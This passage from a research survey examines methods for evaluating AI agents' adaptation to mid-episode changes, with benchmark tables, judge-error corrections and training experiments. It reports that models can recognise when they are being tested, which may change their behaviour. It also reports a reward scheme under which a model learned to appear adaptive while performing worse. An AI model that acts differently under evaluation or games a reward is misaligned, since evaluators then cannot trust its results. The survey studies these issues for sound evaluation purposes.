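A low score means little if no agent could have done much better. In Ye's calendar test, an agent could have scored much higher by following a simple rule, which is to keep using the group of tools that last worked and, when it fails, try the others in turn. If each request needs one successful call, this agent wastes one or two calls per shift and none otherwise, so over 25 requests, 93 to 96 percent of its calls go to the working group. Its set-shifting accuracy, averaged over Ye's nine endings, would be between 0.84 and 0.91. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 with the standard prompt and 0.86 when the prompt described nearly the same rule.

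When the evidence is noisy, the ideal observer is a better baseline. For tasks too complicated for either baseline, evaluators can test people. Bai and colleagues did this with students, who passed every checkpoint on the disturbed websites. The comparison is fair only if the people have the same information and tools as the agents. Human tests are expensive, and many benchmarks lack them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which checks its own benchmark against the standards in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

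### Tasks chosen by one model

When benchmark designers keep only the tasks that a certain model can solve, they give that model an advantage. Suppose two models can each adapt to half of all changes, and the two halves overlap only by chance. If the designers discard every change that the first model can't adapt to, it will score 100 percent and the second will score about 50 percent.

Singh and colleagues' filter is milder, because a change passes if GPT-5.5 handles it at least once in eight attempts. A change that GPT-5.5 can handle half the time will almost certainly pass, and one it can handle 5 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance. Nothing, however, removes changes that GPT-5.5 can handle but the other models cannot.

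Singh and colleagues also require a working reference solution, so they don't need this filter to show that a task is solvable. Huang and colleagues rely on such solutions in ReScopeBench and replay each one to confirm that it succeeds within the resource limits. Designers who want a model to screen the tasks could repeat the screening with several models and check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

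### Mistakes by model judges

A judge's mistakes usually make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose one agent notices 90 percent of changes and another notices 50 percent. The judge recognises 80 percent of the cases in which an agent noticed, and wrongly gives credit in 10 percent of the others. It will report 73 and 45 percent, which shrinks a 40-point difference to 28. If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the true rate is

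true rate = (reported rate − false-credit rate) / (recognition rate − false-credit rate)

For the first agent, this gives (0.73 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.90. The correction works only if the error rates are right for that agent, so the evaluator should hand-label some runs from every agent, both with and without a change.

A second model judge is a cheaper but weaker check. Huang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol repeat all 433,850 of GPT-6 Astra's decisions about what agents' notes contained, and the two agreed on about 99 percent. That shows the instructions were clear enough for two models to apply in the same way, but both models come from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues also say that agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

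### Agents that expect a trick

A warning in the prompt, such as the one in ToolMaze, can affect the result by making the agent suspicious, so the evaluator should also test the warning in runs where nothing changes.

Prompting an agent to check its work sometimes doesn't make it check more. Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to verify their answers in increasingly strong terms, up to an instruction not to submit anything unless their own checks were convincing. This had little effect on how the agents verified their work, whereas giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. Before concluding that checking doesn't help an agent recover, an evaluator should confirm from the transcripts that the agent did extra checking.

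An agent may also work out that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, and developers have released stronger models since.

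The experiment measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, and the question itself may suggest to them that they are being tested. It doesn't show that they think about this while working, or that they act differently if they do. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

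In a test with a mid-episode change, an agent that suspects it is being tested could score higher or lower as a result. It may look for traps and catch the switch to pounds sooner than it would in ordinary work. Or it may decide that the strange prices are a flaw in the simulation and carry on, since no real user will be charged. Searching transcripts for mentions of a test, as Ye did, is a useful first step. The 37 explicit references to a test in MiMo-V2.5's reasoning came from only 8 of 273 episodes. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the absence of such references is only weak evidence that it didn't.

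The evaluator could check more directly whether the change reveals that the task is a test. They could cut transcripts off just before and just after the prices switch to pounds, then ask a separate copy of the model whether each one looks like a test. Transcripts from unchanged runs, cut at the same two points, would show how much suspicion grows without the change. If suspicion jumps only when the prices change, the change is too artificial, and the evaluator should replace it with one that happens on real hotel sites, such as a room selling out.

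## Whether results carry over to other kinds of change

Even a test with every control in place covers only some kinds of change. An agent that copes well when a hotel fills up may still miss a switch from dollars to pounds. If all these tests measure one general ability to adapt, a developer can run the cheapest one and expect similar results for other kinds of change, but if they measure separate skills, the developer has to test each kind that matters.

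If adapting to change is a single ability, models that do well on one test should do well on the others, and training a model to handle failing tools should also help it with new rules and redesigned web pages. If it is several skills, a model's rank should vary from test to test, and training should help mainly with changes like those in the training tasks.

General competence complicates both predictions. A model that is better at everything will score higher on every test, even if coping with a tool that stops working and coping with a new rule take unrelated abilities. A correlation between two tests is therefore evidence of a shared ability only if it remains after controlling for the models' scores when nothing changes. Likewise, a gain from training on altered environments counts as evidence only if it is larger than the gain from the same amount of ordinary training.

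### Do the same models do well on different tests?

No published study seems to correlate models' scores across clearly different kinds of mid-episode change. The closest is *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests ten models by making information missing, redundant or incorrect at four points in an agent's interaction. The models' sensitivity depended more on which point was disturbed than on the type of disturbance, and their main weakness differed between task environments. These results are more consistent with several separate skills than with a single general one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives separate scores for robustness to failing services, harmless changes such as reordered data, and reworded instructions, but those scores could still be correlated.

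Seven models have been tested on both STT-Arena, where events invalidate a plan, and ToolMaze, where tools fail, so published results allow a rough check of whether performance carries over. The table gives the models' success rates in percent, from Hui and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. Each silent-fault figure is the average of the success rates under transient and permanent faults.

| Model | STT-Arena | ToolMaze, no fault | ToolMaze, silent faults | ToolMaze, silent faults with warning |
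|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2 | 71.3 | 7.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.7 | 77.0 | 5.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 28.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.3 | 75.8 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.3 | 69.8 | 10.9 | 22.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 12.5 | 41.5 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

With ToolMaze's standard prompt, the rank correlation between models' scores on silent faults and on STT-Arena is −0.21, so doing well on one doesn't predict doing well on the other. With the prompt that warns about faults, the correlation is 0.75. Part of the reason for the difference is that without the warning all seven models score between 3 and 11 percent, so small differences decide the ranking.

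Some of the 0.75 comes from general competence, since success on ToolMaze's fault-free tasks also correlates with both scores. A *partial correlation* removes that part. If X is the STT-Arena score, Y the score on silent faults with a warning, and Z the fault-free score, then

partial correlation = (r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²) × (1 − r_YZ²))

With r_XY = 0.75, r_XZ = 0.64 and r_YZ = 0.82, the partial correlation between X and Y, controlling for Z, is 0.51. With only seven models, that is not distinguishable from zero. Even a simple rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Leaving out Qwen3.5-397B, which also wrote STT-Arena's tasks and played its simulated user, raises r_XY from 0.75 to 0.94. One model shouldn't change the result that much, and a proper study would need several times as many models.

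Correlations within one benchmark are higher. On the three sets of altered terminal tasks built by Singh and colleagues, the seven models rank in a similar order by the share of their original success that they lost, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. But the same procedure generated all the changes, and every task involves typing commands into a terminal. Models that solved more of the original tasks also tended to lose a smaller share, so general competence could explain much of the agreement here too.

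### GPT-5.5 in three tests

GPT-5.5 is the only model that appears in all three of AGNI, ToolMaze and Ye's calendar test. The last column shows its score with the change divided by its score without the change.

| Test and measure | Without a change | With a change | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNI, Endless Terminals, success | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% |
| AGNI, Terminal-Bench 2, success | 88.8% | 79.7% | 90% |
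| ToolMaze, success averaged over four faults | 70.0% | 31.2% | 45% |
| Calendar test, requests completed after a shift to new tools | 98% | 87% | 89% |
| Calendar test, share of calls to the working tools after the same shift | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |

Whether GPT-5.5 looks robust or fragile depends on the benchmark and the metric. It has the highest success rate on two of AGNI's three altered task sets and comes within 0.2 points of the best on the third. It ranks second of nine models on ToolMaze's combined score. In the calendar test, it ranks third of four models on set-shifting accuracy but completes the most requests, because it calls several groups of tools at once.

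ToolMaze's warning raised GPT-5.5's average success under faults from 31.2 to 43.6 percent. That gain can't be compared with the gain from Ye's prompt, because Ye's prompt probably worked mostly by stopping the model from mixing groups of tools.

Dividing by the score without a change puts the rows in the same units, but they still aren't directly comparable. ToolMaze's 45 percent is an average over four equally weighted faults, two of them silent, and a different mix would give a different number. The changes also happen at different times. AGNI alters the environment before the first step, ToolMaze breaks a tool when the agent first calls it, and the calendar test changes the tools after the old ones have worked for many requests. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort with up to 32 turns in AGNI and at medium effort in Ye's main harness, while ToolMaze allowed 25 steps.

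GPT-5.5 built AGNI's altered tasks and also wrote ToolMaze's 400 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two models took the top two places on ToolMaze. They may be the strongest models, but tasks written by a third model would be a fairer test of that.

Comparing models within each test avoids some of these problems. Under ToolMaze's faults, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 31.1 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.5. The two models differed clearly in the calendar test, but which one was ahead depended on the measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had higher set-shifting accuracy, 0.38 against 0.14, but completed only about 73 percent of requests, while GPT-5.5 completed 92 percent.

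### What training on altered environments improves

Training experiments can give better evidence than correlations because researchers can change what a model has practised and keep everything else the same. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tasks from Endless Terminals. Their main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces what it did in the better attempts. They also tried ECHO, which adds practice in predicting what the terminal will print.

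The training sets were equal in size, and none of the test tasks appeared in them.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks and altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO on the same tasks in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

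Ordinary GRPO made the model better at the tasks but no better at coping with changes. Both before and after training, it kept a fifth of its success when the environment changed. Training in altered environments more than doubled that share. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about adapting beyond how to do the task.

ECHO, however, improved the model's performance on the altered tasks almost as much without training it on any altered environments. A model that has learned to predict the terminal's output may recognise unexpected output more easily, much as a world model does. Singh and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and ECHO's better performance on ordinary tasks must account for part of the gain.

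The test changes were similar to the training changes. The same procedure produced both, using the same four categories, and the tasks came from the same collection. On TB-Lite, a separate collection, training in altered environments raised success on altered tasks only from 2.7 percent with ordinary GRPO to 5.0 percent, a difference of fewer than three of the 118 tasks.

The skill may still have transferred despite the small gain, because these models can do few of TB-Lite's tasks even without the changes. The larger Qwen3-14B went from 2.9 to 5.5 percent on the altered tasks, but it solved only 17 to 19 percent of the originals. The share of its original success rate that it kept on the altered tasks rose from 17 to 29 percent on TB-Lite and from 38 to 53 percent on Endless Terminals, which are similar improvements. But TB-Lite has different tasks with much the same kind of change, so neither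 test shows whether the training would help with a hidden rule or a price given in pounds without notice.

Singh and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised success on the altered Endless Terminals tasks from 29.5 to 37.9 percent. They then tried rewarding the behaviour directly. One scheme gave credit for attempting new fixes after a labelled diagnosis or revision. The model then used one of those two labels within two calls after 88.2 percent of its failures, up from 31.5 percent, but its success fell to 25.1 percent and far more of its commands failed. A model can learn to look as if it is adapting without getting better at it, so evaluators should be careful about treating such labels as evidence that it has noticed a change.

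### STT-Agent-4B and PALADIN

Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to handle the kinds of events in STT-Arena. Fine-tuning it on 2,212 recorded runs raised its overall success rate from 10.57 to 25.11 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 27.17 percent. One of the paper's tables gives only the fine-tuned result. The final result matches that of the much larger GLM-5.1 but is 8 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6.

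Before the runs were used for fine-tuning, a language model edited them to remove blind retries and add checks after each change. The model fine-tuned on unedited runs scored 23.10 percent and made more than twice as many tool calls as the one fine-tuned on edited runs.

Success rose most on the impossible tasks, from 10.0 to 64.4 percent, compared with a rise from 10.7 to 21.5 percent on the solvable ones. Impossible tasks make up 13 percent of the benchmark but account for 43 percent of the overall gain. They require an agent to recognise that a goal is out of reach, which is a different skill from finding another route to it.

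The training and test events were again very similar. The same model generated both through the same pipeline, using the same nine event types. The gain therefore shows that a small model can learn to handle these events, but not that it would do better with broken tools or redesigned websites.

PALADIN, a training method that Vuddanti and colleagues published in 2025, produced the largest gain, raising agents' rate of recovery from tool failures from 23.75 to 89.86 percent. According to Singh and colleagues, it trains agents on predefined kinds of failure with demonstrations of how to recover from them. An agent can do well on such failures by learning the right response to each kind of error. Learning those responses is valuable if the same errors occur in practice, but a high recovery rate is weak evidence that the agent can handle a change that produces no error.

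### Lessons tied to small details

Training on a perturbation can also teach a model a shortcut. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen models had to choose the right tool from a list. After training with one added tool, accuracy was 70.8 percent when the correct tool came first and 16.5 percent when a costlier equivalent came first. The model had learned to rely on the tools' order. Training that only shuffled the list reversed the bias, and combining shuffling with duplicate tools cut the difference to 10–14 points. A test that always listed the correct tool first would have made the first model look robust.

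Chen and colleagues tested agents that saved reusable skills on one version of a site and then worked on another version or theme. With a method called ASI, average success across DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 53.7 percent on the original site to 41.8 percent on the changed one, and to 15.8 percent when an overlay also blocked the page. This was a harder test of transfer than those in AGNI and STT-Arena because nothing in the training resembled the overlay.

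The broken skills probably explain only part of the drop. ASI's agents made 18 skill calls per 100 tasks on the original site and 10 on the changed one, so they did most of their work with ordinary clicks and typing. The changed site may also be harder for any agent.

Chen and colleagues then kept a set of ASI's saved skills fixed and had GPT-5 mini compare possible actions by whether the current page allowed them. If adapting is one ability, a general method like this should help with every kind of change. Success rose in all six conditions, from an average of 37.9 to 41.3 percent, but the gain varied. It was 6.6 points when an overlay blocked the original site and only 0.5 points on the changed site without an overlay.

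### Holding out a whole kind of change

The evidence fits a mixture of general competence and narrower skills somewhat better than a single ability to adapt. Models' rankings change from one test to another, and training helps most on the tests that most resemble it. But no one has yet tested the single-ability view fairly, because the main training experiments use the same kinds of change for training and testing.

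The missing experiment would test models on kinds of change left out of their training. Researchers could train one copy of a model on failing tools, a second on hidden rules and a third on changing web pages, give a fourth the same amount of ordinary practice, and test all four on all three kinds of change. If training on failing tools raised scores by 20 points on new tool failures and 15 on hidden rules, compared with ordinary practice, that would be strong evidence of a shared ability. If the gain on hidden rules were only 1 point, the model would have learned a skill specific to tools.

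Some existing designs partly test whether results carry over to other kinds of change. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) keeps its test tasks separate from its training tasks, which guards against memorised answers but not against memorised responses to a type of fault. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) inserts unexpected results into successful runs and trains the model to correct for them. It generates these disturbances without using any information about the variations in the test. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renames an agent's tools after training, for example from "search" to "find", and returns an error if the agent uses the old name. Adding this renaming check to the four-way experiment would show whether a copy that seemed to have learned to adapt had only learned the names of its tools.
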